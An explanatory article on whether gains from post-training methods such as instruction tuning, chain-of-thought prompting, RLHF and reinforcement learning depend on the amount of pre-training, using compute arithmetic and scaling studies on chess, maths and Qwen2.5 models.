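# Do post-training gains depend on large-scale pre-training?

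## What do pre-training, post-training and inference compute mean, and what is dependence?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers build it in stages. In pre-training, usually the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Researchers call the result a base model. Post-training is all the training that comes after. It consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that earned a reward. Inference compute is the computation the model uses to produce answers after training ends.

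The later stages can improve a model a great deal, but it is less clear whether they would do so without a strong base model. The answer affects how developers should spend their computing budgets. Advances in post-training make a large pre-training run a better investment if post-training helps models more the more pre-training they have had, and a worse one if it helps weak base models most. They could also make no difference. Telling these cases apart takes some arithmetic and care about units.

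### One model, from raw text to an answer

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published every stage of its development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. It is trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

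Two shorter stages with the same objective follow, and they complete the base model. Midtraining uses text richer in mathematics, code, and questions with answers. The other stage uses long documents so that the model can handle long inputs. The boundary with post-training is a little blurred, because the midtraining text already includes instructions and worked reasoning, which the developers added to prepare the model for post-training.

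Post-training of the "Think" version starts with supervised fine-tuning on answers that contain long written-out reasoning. Direct preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to shift the model towards the better one in each pair. Finally, in RL, the model attempts problems, many of which have answers that a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. When a user later asks something, the model writes out reasoning and then an answer, one token at a time.

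Building the Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, the processors used for training, and post-training took about 9 days. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts about 1.05 million GPU-hours for the pre-training run and 97,000 for the preference and RL stages of the Think version. These counts cover only the final runs. Across the whole Olmo 3 family, 82% of GPU-hours went to experiments, failed runs and tuning. That share was over 91% for the post-training stages and 68.5% for pre-training, so comparing only the final runs understates how much compute post-training used relative to pre-training.

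Inference also happens during training. In Olmo 3's RL, attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in the Think version's preference and RL stages. The GPUs that update the parameters were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for generated text. It is therefore useful to have a separate term, deployment compute, for inference that serves users.

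### Counting the compute

Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and two approximations do nearly all the work:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Both come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as the first step, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which closely matches the rule's estimate of 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵.

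For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the main pre-training run takes about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating a single 10,000-token answer takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁴. The model would have to write about 1.65 billion such answers before generation used as much compute as pre-training. The parameter count cancels out of this comparison, so a model of any size reaches that point once it has written three times as many tokens as it read in pre-training.

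Calculating RL compute combines the two formulas. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for generating each token of an attempt, 6 for learning from it, and 2 more if a frozen copy of the model also scores the attempt, for a total of 8 or 10. Generation is therefore a quarter or a fifth of RL's FLOP, yet it used most of the energy in Olmo 3's RL. Generating tokens one at a time uses a GPU far less efficiently than processing a known text in parallel, so the same number of FLOP can take quite different amounts of time and money.

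The formulas are approximate. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. Kaplan and colleagues also dropped a term that grows with the number of tokens in view. The ratio of this term to the 2 × parameters they kept is the number of tokens in view divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). With a width of 5,000 and 10,000 tokens in view, the dropped term is about a sixth of what they kept, which is tolerable for most purposes but not negligible for models that reason at length. Ettinger and colleagues limit this term by restricting three of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

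### Measuring a base model and what a method adds

"More pre-training" is ambiguous because pre-training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, can grow through a larger model or more text. Researchers call the split that gives the best predictions for a fixed training budget compute-optimal. The rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 was trained on more than 170 tokens per parameter. Developers overtrain small models in this way because every later answer takes 2 × parameters of compute per token, so a smaller model takes less compute to run.

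Pre-training loss puts both routes on one scale. To calculate it, developers run the model on text it has not seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token, and average the results. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives perplexity, which is 4 in this example, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Both also depend on the test text and on how developers split text into tokens, so losses from different model families may not be comparable.

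Loss does not tell us whether a model can solve a problem. For that, much of the literature uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this over the problems:

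pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k from all n)

They show three programming problems on which one sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaged over the three, pass@1 is 36%. With a hundred samples, the same model is almost certain to solve the two easier problems and has a 39% chance of solving the hardest, so pass@100 is about 80%. Pass@100 measures whether the model can produce a correct answer in a hundred attempts, but someone who wants to use that answer still needs a way to recognise it among them.

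Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement as an enhancement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of post-training enhancements (prompting and tools as well as further training), defines it by measuring a model trained with compute C, first without the enhancement and then with it. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach the improved score, assuming optimal training throughout. The gain is C′/C, so if a model without the enhancement would need three times the compute to match, the gain is 3. The figure applies to one benchmark, one family of models and one size of model, and it may well change with size.

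### Four ways to depend on a base model

Suppose someone reports that a method "works better on larger models". That could mean several things.

Dependence could mean only that a stronger base model starts higher and stays higher after post-training. In that case, the final score depends on pre-training but the gain from post-training does not.

Or the stronger model may gain more per unit of effort. Shen and colleagues describe RL over a limited range by a straight line, where each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed amount, the slope, to the score. If the slope is 5 points for a small model and 10 for a large one, a hundredfold increase adds 10 points to the small model's score and 20 to the large model's.

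A method can also have a threshold below which it fails. RL can fail this way because it learns from attempts that earn a reward. If a training run samples eight attempts per problem and the base model succeeds once in ten tries, at least one attempt succeeds 57% of the time. If the base model succeeds once in ten thousand tries, that falls to 0.08%, and the run has almost nothing to learn from. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named the general pattern, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

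Finally, pre-training may raise the ceiling, the score a model approaches however long the method runs. A short experiment can miss this effect, because two models with ceilings of 50% and 70% can have similar scores for a long time as they improve. Shen and colleagues use their straight line partly because the full curve is S-shaped and only very long runs show where it levels off.

### Complements and substitutes

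Suppose we apply the same method to a small base model that solves 20% of a set of problems and a large one that solves 40%. The method's effect on the value of pre-training depends on how the two models' gains compare.

| Case | Small model after (20% before) | Large model after (40% before) | Large model's lead after (20 points before) | Value of extra pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 30% | 50% | 20 points | Unchanged |
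| Complements | 30% | 65% | 35 points | Higher |
| Substitutes | 45% | 50% | 5 points | Lower |

If the method improves both base models equally, moving from the small one to the large one adds 20 points with or without the method. If pre-training and the method are complements, the same move adds 35 points once the developer has the method, so inventing it has made pre-training more valuable. If they are substitutes, the move adds only 5 points with the method. The large model is still better, but a developer might reasonably decline to pay for it.

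If pre-training raises the value of a method, the method raises the value of pre-training by the same amount. In the complements case, the method adds 10 points to the small model and 25 to the large one, so pre-training increases the gain from the method by 15 points. Pre-training adds 20 points without the method and 35 with it, so the method also increases the gain from pre-training by 15 points.

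However, applying "the same method" to two models can mean giving them the same number of attempts or the same amount of compute. Training on a token takes more than four times as much compute for a 32-billion-parameter model as for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model therefore uses far more compute if attempts are equal, and gets far less practice if compute is equal. A method could look like a complement to pre-training when attempts are equal but neutral when compute is equal. Either comparison is valid, but a question about budgets calls for equal compute.

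### The verdict can turn on the scale

So far we have measured gains in percentage points, but the choice of scale can change whether a method counts as a substitute for pre-training or a complement to it. Suppose a method raises a weak model's success rate from 20% to 30% and a strong model's from 80% to 88%. The weak model gains more in percentage points, 10 against 8, so the method is a substitute on that scale. We could also measure the gains in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each point is harder to gain. The strong model then gains more, 0.61 against 0.54, so the method is a complement.

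Measuring gains in log-odds also changes how one row of the toy table is classified. In the equal-gains row, the small model's rise from 20% to 30% is a gain of 0.54 in log-odds, while the large model's rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of only 0.41, so on that scale the row shows substitutes. The classifications of the other two rows don't change.

The right scale seems to depend on what the model is for. Someone who pays per solved problem should care about points, while someone whose task needs ten steps in a row to succeed should care about reliability. If the steps are independent, going from 80% to 88% per step raises the chance of finishing from 11% to 28%, while going from 20% to 30% leaves it at practically zero. Compute-equivalent gain is another scale, and a natural one for dividing a budget, but it needs a trustworthy curve of score against compute.

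Some findings hold whichever scale is used to measure performance. If a method leaves a small model at exactly 20% and raises a large one from 40% to 50%, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make the two gains equal. A genuine threshold, below which a method produces no gain, is therefore unusually good evidence of dependence.

An apparent jump in ability may not be genuine, because a harsh metric can make steady progress look sudden. If an answer counts only when ten tokens in a row are right, raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 70% to 90% moves the score from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sets out Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument that apparent emergence comes from metrics of this kind. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports abilities that appear only below a certain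 pre-training loss, even on continuous metrics, and proposes defining emergence by loss instead of model size. Some thresholds may therefore disappear under a smoother metric while others remain.

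## Which post-training methods worked only on large models?

In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that several new post-training methods did little for small language models or even made them worse. Developers have since got most of these methods to work on much smaller models. The early results looked like strong evidence that post-training gains depend on pre-training, but to judge whether they are, we need to know why the small models failed at the time.

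### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tried it on a family of Google base models in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, grouped them into 12 types of task, and tested each model on types it had not seen during tuning. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, improved on most datasets. With no worked examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 20 of 25 datasets.

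Wei, Bosma and colleagues then compared models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest on unseen types of task but made the other three worse. They suggest, but did not test, that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have filled a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

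The crossover, between 8 and 68 billion parameters, was measured with only one mixture of tasks. Adding more types of task kept improving performance with no sign of levelling off, so the crossover might be at a different size with another mixture. Even the 137-billion-parameter model improved on only three of seven datasets where the task was to complete a sentence or something similar, which is close to what it had already learned in pre-training.

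### Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain of thought is a series of written steps that leads to an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to produce one without any training. For most of their maths tests they put the same eight solved problems in the prompt, once with only the answers and once with the reasoning written out. These are some of their results on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems:

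| Model | Parameters | Answers only | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
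| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and OpenAI had already trained the GPT-3 versions used here to follow instructions. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters.

Their own results show that the threshold depends on more than the number of parameters. PaLM already gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM lost slightly on GSM8K but gained between 1.5 and 4.3 points on the other four maths benchmarks, whereas LaMDA and GPT-3 models of about the same size lost on all five. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, the small PaLM rose from 55% to 75%, nearly as large a gain as the 62-billion-parameter version's.

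Chain of thought helped only when the model wrote meaningful steps before its answer. To test whether the extra computation alone would help, Wei, Wang and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA write a row of dots instead of reasoning. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with answers only. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either (6.1%). The method could therefore work only on a model that was able to write useful steps, which would explain why the small models failed.

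Small models were weak at arithmetic, and many of their outputs repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Larger models made subtler mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can come from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter version converted the feet to inches and got 8. In a sample of 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter model, 20 were misunderstandings like this one and 18 were missing steps. The larger model corrected a substantial portion of both.

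Some of these weaknesses were easy to fix. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, scored 16.6% on MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, with answers only and 19.1% with a chain of thought. When a program recalculated the equations in its reasoning, the score rose to 42.7%, so much of its apparent inability to reason was bad arithmetic. On the harder GSM8K problems, UL2 scored only 6.9% even with the recalculated equations.

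### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and RL then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Early results were again better for larger models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that modest interventions to make a model helpful, honest and harmless helped larger models more. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that smaller models got worse on a wide variety of evaluations after RLHF, which the paper calls an "alignment tax". Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on language tasks when the prompt contained no examples, and did as well as before when it contained a few.

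OpenAI reported contrary results the same year. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. Davidson and colleagues point out that the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarisation. InstructGPT showed little or no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

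A small model with RLHF beating a large one without it shows that RLHF is powerful, but not that it replaces pre-training, because the large model might gain just as much from RLHF, or more. RLHF also took little compute compared with pre-training. According to OpenAI's figures, supervised fine-tuning and RL for the 175-billion-parameter model together took 1.8% of GPT-3's training compute, so a developer who had already trained a large base model had little reason not to use RLHF.

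*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on the economics of training, cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, to support the claim that RL works better on models with more pre-training. The quote comes from *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation in which the company's co-founders recalled their time at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of them said language models had appealed to them because such systems would have to understand implicit human knowledge. Amodei then brought up RLHF, which he called "the whole reason" for scaling up, because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

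Amodei's "the whole reason" is probably an exaggeration, because another co-founder immediately gave a second reason, that forecasting AI trends would help people take them and their concern with safety seriously. The remark is good evidence of what people at OpenAI believed at the time, but weak evidence about RL, because Amodei gave no model sizes or scores and was talking about human feedback rather than RL on problems with checkable answers.

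### What a compute-equivalent gain leaves out

By 2023 there were many such methods, and their results were hard to compare because each came with its own benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues sorted them into five kinds and estimated their compute-equivalent gains. One example of each kind:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training compute | Inference compute |
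|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding (a program that organises many calls to a model) | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
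| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Orca, a small model that learned from a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gain is typically between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-time compute required was under 10% of pre-training compute in every case, and often under 0.1%.

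They used only published results, looking for a smaller model with the enhancement that outperformed a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM's score on MAWPS about as much as a 9-fold increase in training compute. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% when prompted with answers only and 80.3% with a chain of thought, slightly above the 79.2% that the 540-billion-parameter model scored with answers only. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so 6 × parameters × tokens gives 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger, a ratio of 8.7.

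The same calculation gives a much smaller gain for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, so the single figure of "over 9" doesn't show how the gain varies with model size. A chain of thought raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MAWPS score from 26.2% to 30.5%. If scores without a chain of thought rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between 8 and 62 billion parameters, about 1.3 times the compute would have had the same effect. At 62 billion parameters, the figure is about 9. The 540-billion-parameter model reached 93.3% with a chain of thought, higher than any PaLM model without one, so this method can't give a figure for it.

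Davidson and colleagues estimated each gain at the model size used in the original paper, and they warn against extrapolating it to larger models. They also say that larger models often benefit more from post-training enhancements, such as chain-of-thought prompting and Toolformer, whose small versions struggled to learn to use tools. However, they consider it unclear how the compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute.

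A gain that varies with size also makes the measure ambiguous. The paper measures how much more compute a model without the enhancement would need to catch up, which is about 9 times as much for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on MAWPS. We could instead measure how much compute the enhancement saves a developer who wants to keep the same score. Under the same straight-line assumption, PaLM with a chain of thought would need about 29 billion parameters to match the 61.8% that the 62-billion-parameter model scores without one, a saving of only about a factor of two.

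Orca and chain-of-thought prompting had similar gains, with multipliers of about 10 and over 9, but they have opposite consequences for pre-training. Orca needs a stronger model to learn from, so its method can help weaker models catch up but cannot improve the strongest model in existence. That makes it a substitute for pre-training. Chain-of-thought prompting, at least on hard problems, did most for models that already had a lot of pre-training.

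Some gains are also large only because extra pre-training helps so little with the task. When the prompt showed answers without reasoning, PaLM's score on joining the last letters of words rose only from 2.6% at 8 billion parameters to 7.6% at 540 billion. A chain of thought took the smallest model above 18%, a gain equivalent to more than 67 times the pre-training compute. The largest PaLM had also seen fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal 20. Davidson and colleagues say that this inflated their estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, and they found smaller gains in a more recent set of models.

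### Did the scoring create the thresholds?

GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer, so Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's objection to harsh metrics applies to it. The objection explains the steepness of the curves better than it explains the harm to small models. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and one model gets each step right 50% of the time while another does so 80% of the time. If they write out the steps, they solve the problem 3% and 33% of the time. If they score 5% and 10% when they answer directly, writing out the steps lowers the weaker model's score by 2 points and raises the stronger model's by 23. Accuracy on each step improves smoothly, but the method still hurts models below a certain point and helps those above it, whichever scale we use to measure the results. In practice, then, the thresholds of 2021 and 2022 were real, even if nothing inside the models changed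 abruptly.

Some researchers argue that abrupt changes occur as well. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. That is a real threshold, but there is no particular reason to think that chain-of-thought prompting was limited by one of this kind. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training the same model from different random starting points can also produce two distinct groups of results instead of a spread around an average. Scaling up may then raise the chance that a run acquires an ability, so the average across many runs rises gradually while individual runs still improve abruptly.

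### Which thresholds moved

The model size needed for instruction following and human feedback fell quickly. InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter model appeared six months after the instruction-tuning paper reported that the method harmed performance at 8 billion parameters. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since OpenAI trained on people's demonstrations and preferences and measured helpfulness largely on its customers' requests, while Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested their models on types of task absent from training. Still, a small model could evidently learn to follow instructions with suitable training.

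The 100-billion-parameter threshold for reasoning also fell once developers trained models to reason instead of only prompting them. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers with the mathematical notation intact. Davidson and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the two hardest of four science and maths benchmarks. Size still mattered on the easier two, where even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM. The 13-billion-parameter Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks, though it was distilled from stronger models.

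However, a model with fewer parameters can still take more compute to pre-train. Olmo 3 writes long reasoning with only 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth of GPT-3's 175 billion, but its main pre-training run took more than three times the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP that Davidson and colleagues give for GPT-3. The threshold has fallen a long way in parameters since 2022, but Olmo 3 is not evidence that it has fallen in compute. Minerva and Orca are better evidence of a fall in compute, because their base models used less pre-training compute than GPT-3, although both then needed specialised data.

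A narrower limit on prompting has lasted. A prompt can only draw on steps the model can already write, so it does little for a model whose steps are usually wrong. Fine-tuning on good solutions from people or stronger models avoids this limit by supplying the steps. RL is still subject to it when the model has only its own attempts to learn from.

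## Does reinforcement learning gain more from a stronger base model?

The main reason to expect RL to gain more from a stronger base model is that a model that learns only from its own attempts needs some of them to succeed. Most of the experiments below use some form of the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

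The model also learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed. If it solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups will contain both successes and failures. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, excluded problems whose attempts had all earned the same reward. In a separate test, they permanently removed problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the score that the model approached in the long run. We should therefore expect a stronger base model to gain more from RL on hard problems and less on easy ones, so any experiment's result will depend on how well the problems suit the models.

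RL can achieve early successes without pre-training. AlphaZero learned to play board games entirely by playing against itself. Shen and colleagues argue that this isn't yet practical for language models, because they have so many possible outputs that an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. In practice, RL on language models always starts from a pre-trained model, so the question is how much a better one helps.

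### Chess models with measured amounts of pre-training

Shen and colleagues used chess because they could control every stage of training. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. Each move is written as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81 (the piece, its starting square, its destination and a flag for special cases such as check). Training runs ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens. They discarded every game containing a position from the puzzles used later, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

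They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with written-out reasoning. The reasoning contains only chess moves, listing a series of possible continuations and then the best one. In the RL stage, the model solves a puzzle move by move while the environment supplies the opponent's replies, and it earns a reward of 1 only if every move is right. The researchers ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each with several amounts of pre-training, for 36 runs in total.

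They summarise the results in one law:

score after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

The score is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. C is the RL compute in FLOP, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10²⁰ FLOP. L is the base model's pre-training loss on human games it hasn't seen, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was trained on. The first term, f(L), is the predicted score when C equals C_ref. The second term adjusts for more or less RL compute, and its slope, g(N, T), is how much each tenfold increase adds to the predicted score. For example, a run with 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL is two factors of ten below the reference, so its predicted score is f(L) minus twice the slope.

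The fitted version of the first term is:

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

This gives a score of 9% for a loss of 0.60, 14% for 0.55 and 24% for 0.50, so equal reductions in loss raise the score by increasing amounts. But each reduction takes more pre-training than the last, and Shen and colleagues estimate that no amount of pre-training can bring the loss in chess below about 0.41.

Pre-training loss predicted the score after RL very well. Across models, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scored higher. Loss predicted the score before RL less well. An exponential curve in loss explained 70% of the variation in scores after supervised fine-tuning but before RL, compared with 98% of the variation in fitted scores at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. Perhaps fine-tuning leaves some models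 with behaviors that lower their scores, and RL removes those behaviors, which brings the scores closer to what pre-training would suggest.

A high correlation between loss and the final score could simply mean that the better models started ahead and stayed there. The slope is better evidence that RL itself works better on them. It rose with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The best-fitting formula for it uses both text and size:

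g(N, T) = a + b × log₁₀ T + c × log₁₀ N

The amount of pre-training text affected the gains from RL more than model size did. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, each time leaving out one model size, b (the coefficient for text) was between 0.016 and 0.019, and c (the coefficient for size) was between 0.004 and 0.014. A model with ten times as much pre-training text therefore gains an extra 1.6 to 1.9 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and its lead grows by about 3 or 4 points if RL compute increases a hundredfold. So pre-training and RL are complements here when we measure in points, but the effect is modest.

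Part of the difference in slope could also come from measuring gains in percentage points. Among models that solve fewer than half the puzzles, the same gain in log-odds is a larger gain in percentage points for the model that starts higher.

The law was fairly accurate on runs that Shen and colleagues had left out of the fit. Its typical error was 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from size and text, and 1.0 point when they used the measured loss. When they predicted the runs of their largest models, with 680 million parameters, from the smaller models alone, the error rose to 4.8 points, which is large compared with the effects in question. They treat this as their best estimate of how far off the law might be for models slightly larger than those they tested.

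They also found cases where the slope was misleading. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon came close to their maximum, so their slopes were small even though the models were strong. This fits the argument about groups in which every attempt succeeds, and it means that the slope rises with pre-training only where there is room to improve.

A 200-million-parameter model generated the reasoning examples for every model, so the smallest models learned from a stronger one, which should have narrowed the performance gap between small and large models. But the researchers found that they had failed to apply an intended adjustment for longer inputs during fine-tuning. Applying it helped smaller models most, so the error probably exaggerated the larger models' advantage.

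Chess also differs from language in that answers can be checked exactly and the models need no knowledge of the world. None of the models had more than 1 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues say their numbers describe the structure of the relationship and aren't predictions for language models.

### The same pattern in a mathematics model

To see whether the pattern holds for text, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a corpus of mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions from different points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. A model taken from the middle of a run usually performs worse than it could, so they first gave each version a short final stage of pre-training in which the size of the updates falls to zero. They then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and ran RL on about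 25,000 maths problems.

The versions with more pre-training again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. The rate of improvement rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. As in chess, loss predicted the final score better at higher levels of RL compute.

This result is more relevant to language models than the chess result. Because the model's size never changed, the difference must come from the additional training. But all 14 versions come from a single pre-training run. Most of the text was mathematical, so the result doesn't show that another 100 billion tokens of general text would have helped RL on maths problems as much. The researchers call it early evidence.

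### Larger language models, up to 72 billion parameters

The most systematic evidence for larger models comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They did 63 RL runs on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used about 50,000 maths problems to train both base models and versions that already had some post-training, then tested them on 500 other problems.

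Their law describes the failure rate, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong:

log(failure rate) = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

C is again RL compute, and E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters. The learning efficiency, k(N), determines how fast failures fall. Each tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k), so a larger k means faster learning. It depends on size as follows:

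k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the highest efficiency any model could reach, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. For the Qwen2.5 base models, one of the fits in the paper's appendix gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore has an efficiency of k = 0.135 / (1 + 13.1/7) = 0.047. Ten times the RL compute multiplies its failures by 10^(−0.047) = 0.90, a 10% reduction.

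The table shows the same calculation for five sizes. The last two columns combine it with the models' final scores to estimate how much each model gained from its last tenfold increase in RL compute, assuming it stayed on the fitted line.

| Parameters | k(N) | Cut in failures per tenfold RL compute | Final score | Estimated last gain in points | Estimated last gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
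| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7.0% | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 33.8% | 7.6 | 0.36 |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 0.40 |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54.0% | 11.4 | 0.46 |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 60.7% | 11.8 | 0.48 |

The larger models gain more on all three scales, which is stronger evidence of complementarity than a difference in points alone. Most of the difference is between the smallest and mid-sized models. The estimated gain hardly changes in points or log-odds from 32 to 72 billion parameters.

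Tan and colleagues also conclude that the benefit of size flattens beyond 32 billion parameters. However, their formula flattens at some size regardless of the data, because k(N) can never exceed K_max. The evidence for where this happens is weak, since only one model in the family is larger than 32 billion parameters and the different fits for Qwen2.5 put N₀ anywhere from 11.5 to 28.3 billion. A model with several hundred billion parameters might gain little more from RL than the 72-billion-parameter one, but the study didn't test a model that large.

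With equal compute, smaller models also do better at first because they get more training. The 32-billion-parameter model was ahead early on, and the 72-billion-parameter model overtook it later. A developer with limited compute for RL could therefore do better with the smaller model, even though the larger one learns more from each problem.

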